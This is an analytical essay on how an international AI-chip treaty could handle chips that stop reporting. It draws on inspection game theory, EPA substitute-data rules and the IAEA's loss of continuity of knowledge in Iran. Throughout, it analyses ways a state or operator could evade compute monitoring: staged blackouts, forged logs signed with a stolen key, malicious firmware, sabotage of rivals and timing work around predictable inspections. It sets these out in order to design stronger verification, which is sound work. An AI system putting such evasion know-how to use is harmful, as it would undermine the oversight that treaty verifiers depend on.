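Inspections can make punishment more likely for a cheating state without making it much more likely for an honest one, because an inspector can examine the chips instead of guessing why the reports stopped. But inspectors cannot visit every site that stops reporting. Since the 1960s, game theorists have studied how often inspectors should visit, and much of the early interest came from arms control.

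Suppose only an inspection can lead to a sanction, and inspections always find hidden computing. With the earlier numbers, if inspectors visit 18 per cent of silent sites, a blackout breaks even, since 10 + 0.18 × 500 = 100. A slightly higher rate would deter a blackout.

Inspections also cost the verifier money. Suppose that each one costs 4 units and that catching a violation is worth 200. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if at least 2 per cent of silences are deliberate. If states stop cheating, inspectors find nothing and the verifier is tempted to stop inspecting, which would make cheating worthwhile again. When both sides decide case by case, the verifier ends up inspecting 18 per cent of silences, and 2 per cent of silences are deliberate.

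If the sanction doubles to 1,000, 2 per cent of silences are still deliberate, because the verifier needs to inspect only 9 per cent of silences to keep a cheat at break-even and so inspects less. If the cost of an inspection falls from 4 to 2, the share of silences that are deliberate drops to 1 per cent, because inspections become worthwhile at that lower level.

A treaty can avoid the problem by removing the verifier's choice. It could require inspectors to visit one silent site in five, chosen by lottery. The losses from a blackout would then be 110, more than the gains, even though most inspections would find only broken equipment. A site with one innocent outage a year would be visited about once every five years. Neither side should control the draw, so each could deposit a sealed secret number before the silence, and the two numbers together could determine which site the inspectors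 visit.

The draw must also be unpredictable. Some American air monitors take readings only once every six days, on dates that the EPA publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data and found that the air was significantly worse on the other days. Polluters cut back on monitored days, especially when a city was at risk of exceeding the limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions. A chip operator that knew the inspection dates could likewise schedule forbidden work around them.

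Outside inspectors may also come to depend on the people they inspect. China transferred its air-monitoring stations from local governments to private firms chosen by the central government. Local governments then began to buy more from the firms that monitored them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 presentation of results by Fisman, Wang and Ye, reports that a firm's chance of winning a contract from a government it monitored rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5 per cent. After these purchases, the stations reported 6 per cent less fine-particle pollution, while satellite measurements did not change. A chip treaty could reduce this risk by barring its inspection firms from other business with the states they inspect.

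Inspectors who live on site would make a sanction more likely still. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, so they might notice a secret training run even if every chip stopped reporting. If this raised the chance of a sanction from 10 to 30 per cent, time for repair would comfortably deter a blackout. But an honest state would lose secrecy every week, even without an outage. If that loss were 2 units a week, the total loss under time for repair would be 2.3 units, more than under automatic shutdown.

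Technical backup evidence might be less intrusive, but its error rates are unknown. Ansari found no published figure for how often power monitoring mistakes other computing for AI training. Climate simulations, for example, also draw a lot of power for a long time. Software that classifies workloads has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when operators cooperated. Researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work, and until they do, p and h for a chip treaty will remain guesses.

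### Who pays for reliable equipment?

The rules also affect how hard honest parties try to prevent outages. The company that runs the chips usually loses the computing time, while the state bears the sanction. Splitting the earlier weekly costs between them shows who has a reason to act.

| Default rule | Cost to the operator | Cost to the state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for repair | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
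| Presumed violation | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Automatic shutdown | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

Suppose a second network cable would halve the number of outages and cost 0.5 units a week. With automatic shutdown, the operator would save 0.8 and buy the cable without being asked. If the treaty presumed a violation, the operator would save only 0.1, but the state would save 1.5, so it would have good reason to subsidise the cable or require it. With time for repair, the operator and the state together would save only 0.15, so probably nobody would buy it.

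A state that plans to cheat may prefer unreliable equipment, since frequent outages make a fake one easier to believe. If the treaty allowed time for repair, the state would lose only 1.2 units a week by letting the outage rate rise from 2 to 10 per cent a week. It would lose 12.8 units a week if the treaty presumed a violation instead.

### Would a rival cause an outage?

A state may welcome an outage that hurts a rival. With the numbers above, each innocent outage does an honest state 15 units of harm if the treaty allows time for repair, 85 if it requires automatic shutdown and 160 if it presumes a violation. Suppose a rival values the damage at half the victim's loss, and that it loses 20 units by cutting a cable or crashing a reporting server, including the risk of getting caught.

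| Default rule | Rival's gain from one outage | Does the attack pay at a cost of 20? |
|---|---|---|
| Time for repair | 7.5 | No |
| Presumed violation | 80 | Yes |
| Automatic shutdown | 42.5 | Yes |

The rules that best deter a blackout are therefore also the ones that reward sabotage. Automatic shutdown lets an attacker slow a competitor's AI work directly, but only if the outage outlasts the chips' licences. If the treaty instead presumes a violation, even a brief attack may be enough to start an accusation, but the accusation succeeds only if the verifier makes a mistake. A rival that sits on the treaty body could cause the outage and then vote to reject the victim's explanation.

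Criminals could also profit from automatic shutdown. At the rental price used earlier, a site with 10,000 chips would lose about $720,000 a day, and its operator might pay a ransom to start receiving licences again.

Fear of retaliation would restrain some rivals, since their own data centres would be equally exposed. The backup links described earlier would also help. A treaty could also excuse any outage that an outsider caused, which would remove most of the reward for provoking a false accusation. But a state could then attack its own reporting system and blame a foreign power.

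## Can one treaty combine the three rules?

A treaty could respond differently to different kinds of silence. It could allow time for repair when one chip fails, restrict what the chips can do when a whole site goes silent, and presume a violation only if the state then refuses to let inspectors in. Within hours, the verifier would have to establish the facts that determine which response applies, and a cheat should not be able to fake those facts easily.

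### What the response could depend on

The number of silent chips and the length of the silence together limit how much the chips could have computed, so a treaty could combine them in a running total of silent chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations takes about 694,000 chip-hours. If the treaty required an inspection at a tenth of that, 100 silent chips would trigger one after 29 days and 10,000 chips after seven hours. A threshold based only on the number of chips would be easier to exploit, because if it were set at 1,000, an operator could silence 999 for any length of time without triggering an inspection.

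Scher and Thiergart describe a similar test for ordinary operation, in which a data centre accounts for its chips' activity and shows that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

The running total would also grow in an honest fleet. With 175 broken chips awaiting repair at any time, a fleet of 100,000 would add 4,200 chip-hours a day and trigger an inspection about every 16 days. That frequency may be reasonable for a fleet of this size, especially if the verifier stopped counting chips that inspectors had confirmed were dead.

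The treaty needs no separate rule for repeated gaps in reporting if the total covers the past 12 months and does not reset when a chip sends a valid report. An operator who silenced groups of chips in turn would add to the same total each time.

Waiting before responding reduces false alarms. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an undated paper on catching smuggled chips, proposes comparing readings over hours or days and flagging a chip only if they are consistently suspicious. It also notes that most attacks that flood a server with traffic last only hours. But 10,000 chips can do a tenth of a forbidden training run in seven hours, so a verifier that waits a few days before accusing the state may still need to restrict the chips on the first day.

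Notice from the operator is useful but proves little. If the operator warns of a firmware update a week ahead, the verifier can send someone to watch. After a cable breaks, a cheating operator can phone the verifier just as an honest one would. Notice should therefore give the operator more time to document the fault, but no extra hours of unmonitored computing. Failure to give notice is more informative, because an honest operator can nearly always reach the verifier by phone.

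Backup evidence gives the verifier the best reason for a milder response. If a trustworthy meter shows that the silent chips have no power, the running total can stop.

### Reports that arrive late

Chips that store their reports during a network outage need a log that the operator cannot edit. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could securely store a count of the workload certificates they have generated, so that nobody can delete one unnoticed. A numbered log based on this idea would work as follows.

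1. Every hour the chip signs a record of its firmware and workload, and gives it the next number in a sequence.
2. It also advances a counter that the hardware allows to go up but never down, for instance by burning out tiny fuses.
3. When the link returns, the verifier sends a fresh nonce, and the chip signs the counter's value together with that nonce.
4. The operator delivers the stored records, and the verifier checks them against the counter.

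Suppose the last record before a two-day outage was number 500, and the counter reads 548 afterwards. The verifier should receive 48 records. If the operator deletes numbers 520 to 530, the sequence has a gap. If it deletes the last ten, the records end at 538 and no longer match the counter. If the counter has reached only 524, the chip recorded nothing for half the outage, and the verifier needs a power meter to tell whether the chip was off.

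Late delivery works only for short summaries and samples. Baker and colleagues calculate that a device recording all data passing between parts of a large cluster would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less.

A complete log can still be false if somebody has compromised the chip. Firmware reports on itself, so malicious firmware may be able to hide that it has been altered, and it could sign invented records with consecutive numbers. Baker and colleagues propose another counter that would advance whenever the chip ran without approved firmware. This might expose the tampering, but it would not reveal what the chip had computed. Even an uncompromised chip may produce an incomplete log if the operator connects it to altered chips that exchange data without recording it.

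A stolen key is also more useful during an outage. No fresh nonces arrive while the link is down, so a thief with the key could forge the whole log on the last day. The verifier would receive 48 false hourly records with valid signatures, so it needs some evidence that does not come from the chip.

### Which backup layers survive the outage?

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider the layers largely independent and think each, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. But layers that detect cheating in different ways may still fail together, which engineers call a common-cause outage. For example, if the taps and meters send their data through the same cable as the chips, a digger that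 cuts the cable can stop the data from all of them.

| Layer | If a network cable breaks | If the power fails | If the state causes the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips can store their reports | Chips stop, along with their reports | Stored reports help unless someone has compromised the chips |
| Network taps | They can keep recording on site | They stop, but so do the chips | The state may disable them |
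| Power meters | They can keep recording on site | With batteries, they can confirm that the power is off | The state may bypass them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Unaffected | Unaffected | They work unless the accomplices are few and loyal |
| National intelligence | Unaffected | Unaffected | It may work, but can be hard to use openly |

Taps and sensors might keep recording when a cable breaks because they don't depend on it. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such devices off the internet so that they cannot leak secrets to the verifier or receive a command to sabotage the site. Inspectors would read the stored data on site while the owner watched, as IAEA inspectors do. But the verifier may learn nothing until an inspector arrives. As a compromise, the devices could send out only the power reading, over a slow satellite link that both sides had inspected.

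Network taps could reveal the most about a silent cluster because they record data passing between its chips. But they are useful only if the data are unencrypted or the state shares the key, and confirming that a cluster ran only its declared workload is still unsolved. The taps that would record the most data would also require engineers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

Power meters are simpler but less informative. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip may use from less than 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its computing capacity, depending on the workload and how well engineers have written the software. This means inspectors cannot simply convert watts into operations. A meter is much better at showing that chips are off, provided inspectors have checked for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Under a graded clause, the operator should therefore switch silent chips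 off where it can, so that the verifier does not have to work out from a meter what the chips are doing.

Staff can provide evidence after any kind of outage. The technician who repaired the cable may know whether somebody cut it deliberately, and the site's managers may know whether the chips kept working. To protect informants, Baker and colleagues would have relevant employees make regular visits of equal length to a building that the verifier controls, so that the employer could not tell who had reported something. Gathering evidence this way takes too long to help in the first hours of an outage, and a state might involve only a few trusted people in a violation. But personnel programmes could start soon, whereas Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the chip and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress.

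### How power stations replace missing readings

The EPA's Acid Rain Program fills gaps in a monitor's data with substitute values that become less favourable as the monitor's record gets worse. Using the highest recent reading is only one step on this scale. *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the steps, which fall under Part 75 of Title 40, dating from 1993.

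Take an invented plant whose sulphur dioxide readings average 200 parts per million in the hours just before and after a gap. Over the previous 720 valid hours, 90 per cent of its readings were at or below 260, 95 per cent were at or below 280, and the highest was 340. The most it could ever emit is 900. The plant would have to report these values for each missing hour:

| Share of readings the monitor has delivered | In a 6-hour gap | In a 30-hour gap |
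|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent or more | 200 | 260 |
| 90 to 95 per cent | 200 | 280 |
| 80 to 90 per cent | 340 | 340 |
| Below 80 per cent | 900 | 900 |

The rule thus treats a short gap leniently only if the monitor rarely fails. The share of hours with readings is calculated over the plant's last 8,760 operating hours, or a year if it never stops, according to eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*. The plant recalculates the share during every hour of a gap. If the plant had no earlier gaps, the share would fall below 95 per cent after about 18 days without readings and below 80 per cent after 73. A long failure therefore leads to harsher treatment before it ends, and a bad record takes a year of operation to clear.

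Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a plant can avoid substitution entirely by running a backup monitor that the regulator certified before the gap. A plant in the lower two bands may also use a lower substitute value if it shows that its sulphur-removing equipment was working. For nitrogen oxides, however, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) allows evidence about pollution controls to fill only occasional gaps. If the monitor delivers less than 90 per cent of its readings, the plant must use the standard procedure, even if the regulator has approved a way to estimate emissions from how the controls were running.

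A chip treaty should not copy the top row of the table. Suppose a plant with a good record switches off its monitor, bypasses its pollution controls for 20 hours and emits 900 parts per million. If it runs cleanly in the hours before and after, it reports 200 for those 20 hours. A chip operator could hide a violation in the same way by complying before and after its chips stop reporting. Engineers know how fast a chip can run, so the verifier can assume a high speed from the first hour without reports.

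The steps between the rows also create odd incentives. If a plant on the 80 per cent line loses one more hour of readings, its figure jumps from 340 to 900, so its managers have a strong reason to supply a reading even if it is unreliable. A running total of chip-hours mostly avoids this because it rises gradually.

### What inspectors can measure again

The IAEA's remedy is different: it measures again. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, seal the containers and leave cameras in the room. While the seals and recordings remain intact, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement, a condition they call continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, they normally return to count, weigh or sample the material. Baker and colleagues quote the agency as calling the work of re-establishing a facility's inventory "time consuming and costly".

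Some material, such as spent reactor fuel inside a closed storage cask, is too hard to measure twice. For such material, the IAEA uses two safeguards that should not fail for the same reason, such as a seal and a camera. A network tap and a battery-powered meter could do the same at a data centre, as long as they did not share a cable.

Inspectors can remeasure only things that still exist and that they can reach. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted in the 2015 nuclear deal. Under a temporary arrangement, IAEA cameras kept recording in places such as workshops for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. But Iran held the recordings and would hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions. That June, sabotage at a workshop in Karaj destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there and badly damaged another. Iran did not produce the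 destroyed camera's recordings. In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board criticised it over unexplained traces of uranium, Iran removed 27 cameras.

The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, some of their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and could not restore it. Even if inspectors counted every centrifuge Iran showed them, they could not be sure there were no others, because they could not establish how many Iran had built while nobody was watching.

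Inspectors knew more about the enriched uranium, because they could still visit the declared plants and measure it. Those visits stopped in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran suspended cooperation. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, not far below weapons grade. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but at the start of 2026 they still could not verify how much of that uranium remained or where it was.

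After an outage, inspectors can find a chip that stopped reporting and read its serial number, much as they can weigh a cylinder of uranium. They would have more trouble establishing what the chip computed, as with the centrifuges that Iran built without cameras watching, because the operator can copy a finished model onto a few drives and take it elsewhere. Counting 10,000 chips the next week would show that nobody had removed them, but not how the operator had used them.

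Iran's case also shows why the duty to hand over delayed records has to be unconditional. Many of the recordings existed, but inspectors could not use them while Iran withheld them as a bargaining tool. A chip treaty should require a state to deliver stored logs by a fixed date, regardless of other disputes.

### Charging silence against a computing cap

Under a treaty with a computing cap, counting silent chips as if they were running, as described earlier, works like Part 75's substitute values. Suppose each state may use 10²⁵ operations a year for large-scale training, and the verifier counts unexplained silence as training. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100 chips that stayed silent all year would add about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations to the state's total, or 13 per cent of its cap. If 10,000 chips went silent for 30 days, they would use up the whole cap.

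The honest fleet with 175 chips awaiting repair would also lose 22 per cent of its cap every year to ordinary breakdowns. Those chips make up less than 0.2 per cent of the fleet's total capacity, but a cap on training alone may be far smaller than that capacity. The verifier should therefore cancel the charge for any chip that inspectors find broken or that a trustworthy meter shows was off, much as Part 75 makes allowance for pollution controls that were working.

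The assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ is about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed, but Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly achieve around 50 per cent in training. At 50 per cent, a fifth of an operator's hidden work would go uncharged. Charging for the full rated speed would close this gap but would raise the honest fleet's charge from 22 to 55 per cent of its cap, unless inspectors promptly confirmed which chips were broken.

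One objection to counting blackouts against a state's cap is that the state could use any unused part of the cap to compute in secret. A state that openly used half its cap could use the other half, 5 × 10²⁴ operations, during a blackout. That is five times the largest training run that the MIRI draft would allow.

If the treaty limits only the total, the objection is weak. The state has done no more training than it could have done openly, and the cap still protects its rival, though the rival has lost information. The objection is much stronger if the treaty also restricts what states may train or requires safety tests. A secret AI model may be more dangerous than a declared one because no outsider has tested it or prepared for it, whereas a tonne of sulphur dioxide does the same damage whether or not anyone measures it.

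The treaty could limit how much silence a state may pay for. If the limit were 5 per cent of the cap, a state could hide at most 5 × 10²³ operations a year, half of what the MIRI draft allows for one run. Beyond that limit, inspectors would have to visit, even if the state offered to pay.

### Eight thousand chips and a cut cable

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a digger cuts the network cable to a site with 8,000 chips that normally report every hour. The deadlines below come from a clause invented for this example. The middle column shows how much of a forbidden run the chips could have completed if nobody had restricted them.

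| Hours after the cut | Share of 10²⁴ operations | What the clause requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per cent | The verifier repeats its challenge and checks its own server |
| 2 | 2 per cent | The operator gives notice and a likely cause |
| 6 | 7 per cent | The operator throttles the chips or switches them off |
| 30 | 35 per cent | Inspectors enter if the chips are still silent |
| 72 | 83 per cent | The treaty's technical body issues a finding |

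At hour 1, the verifier has not received 8,000 expected reports. Chips in other countries are still reporting, so the verifier's server is probably working. The site's power meter, which has a separate satellite link, shows that the chips are drawing about 5.6 megawatts, or 700 watts each, so they are evidently still computing.

In hour 2, the operator phones to say that a cable has broken. The network company confirms that neighbouring businesses have also lost their connection. This supports the operator's account of the cable but does not show what the chips are doing.

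**At hour 6**, the operator can choose how to restrict the chips. Throttling would divide them into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart consider this approach promising because chips need to exchange far less data to answer questions with a model than to train one. One isolated group would take about 226 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. But customers cannot reach the site anyway, so the operator switches all the chips off. The meter falls almost to zero, and the running total stops at 48,000 chip-hours.

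**Hour 30.** Inspectors arrive, check the seals on the meter and look for hidden cables and generators. They compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the registry. The deadline is tight because chips running at their full rated speed could pass the limit after 35 hours. Inspectors could probably meet the deadline only if they already lived in the country.

**At hour 50**, engineers repair the cable and the chips restart. Each chip should deliver six stored records, one for every hour it ran during the outage. If 40 chips have lost their records, the verifier counts 240 chip-hours against the state, a negligible amount.

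At **hour 72**, the technical body finds that the state has explained the outage, because the records match the meter and the inspectors found nothing wrong. Nobody has made an accusation. The 44 hours of shutdown cost the operator at most about $1.1 million at the rental price used earlier.

Now suppose the state cut the cable itself to hide a training run. At hour 6 it claims to have switched the chips off, but the meter still reads 5.6 megawatts. If the state has disabled the meter too, the verifier has lost two separate links in one morning and has good reason to be suspicious. At hour 30 the state turns the inspectors away, which breaches a clear duty. At hour 72 the technical body records the breach and presumes that the state has hidden a forbidden run unless the state shows otherwise.

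The run may finish anyway. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the chips reach the limit at hour 87, only 15 hours after the finding, and no sanction is likely to work that quickly. A state can ignore the order to switch off at hour 6 unless the chips also need licences that expire by then.

A more careful cheat could obey the clause by training for six hours, switching the chips off, repairing the cable before the inspectors were due and trying again the next month. Each outage would give it 7 per cent of a forbidden run, so it would need 15 outages to complete one. But the second outage would bring the cumulative total to 96,000 chip-hours, above the 69,000 that trigger an inspection no matter how quickly the operator repairs the cable.
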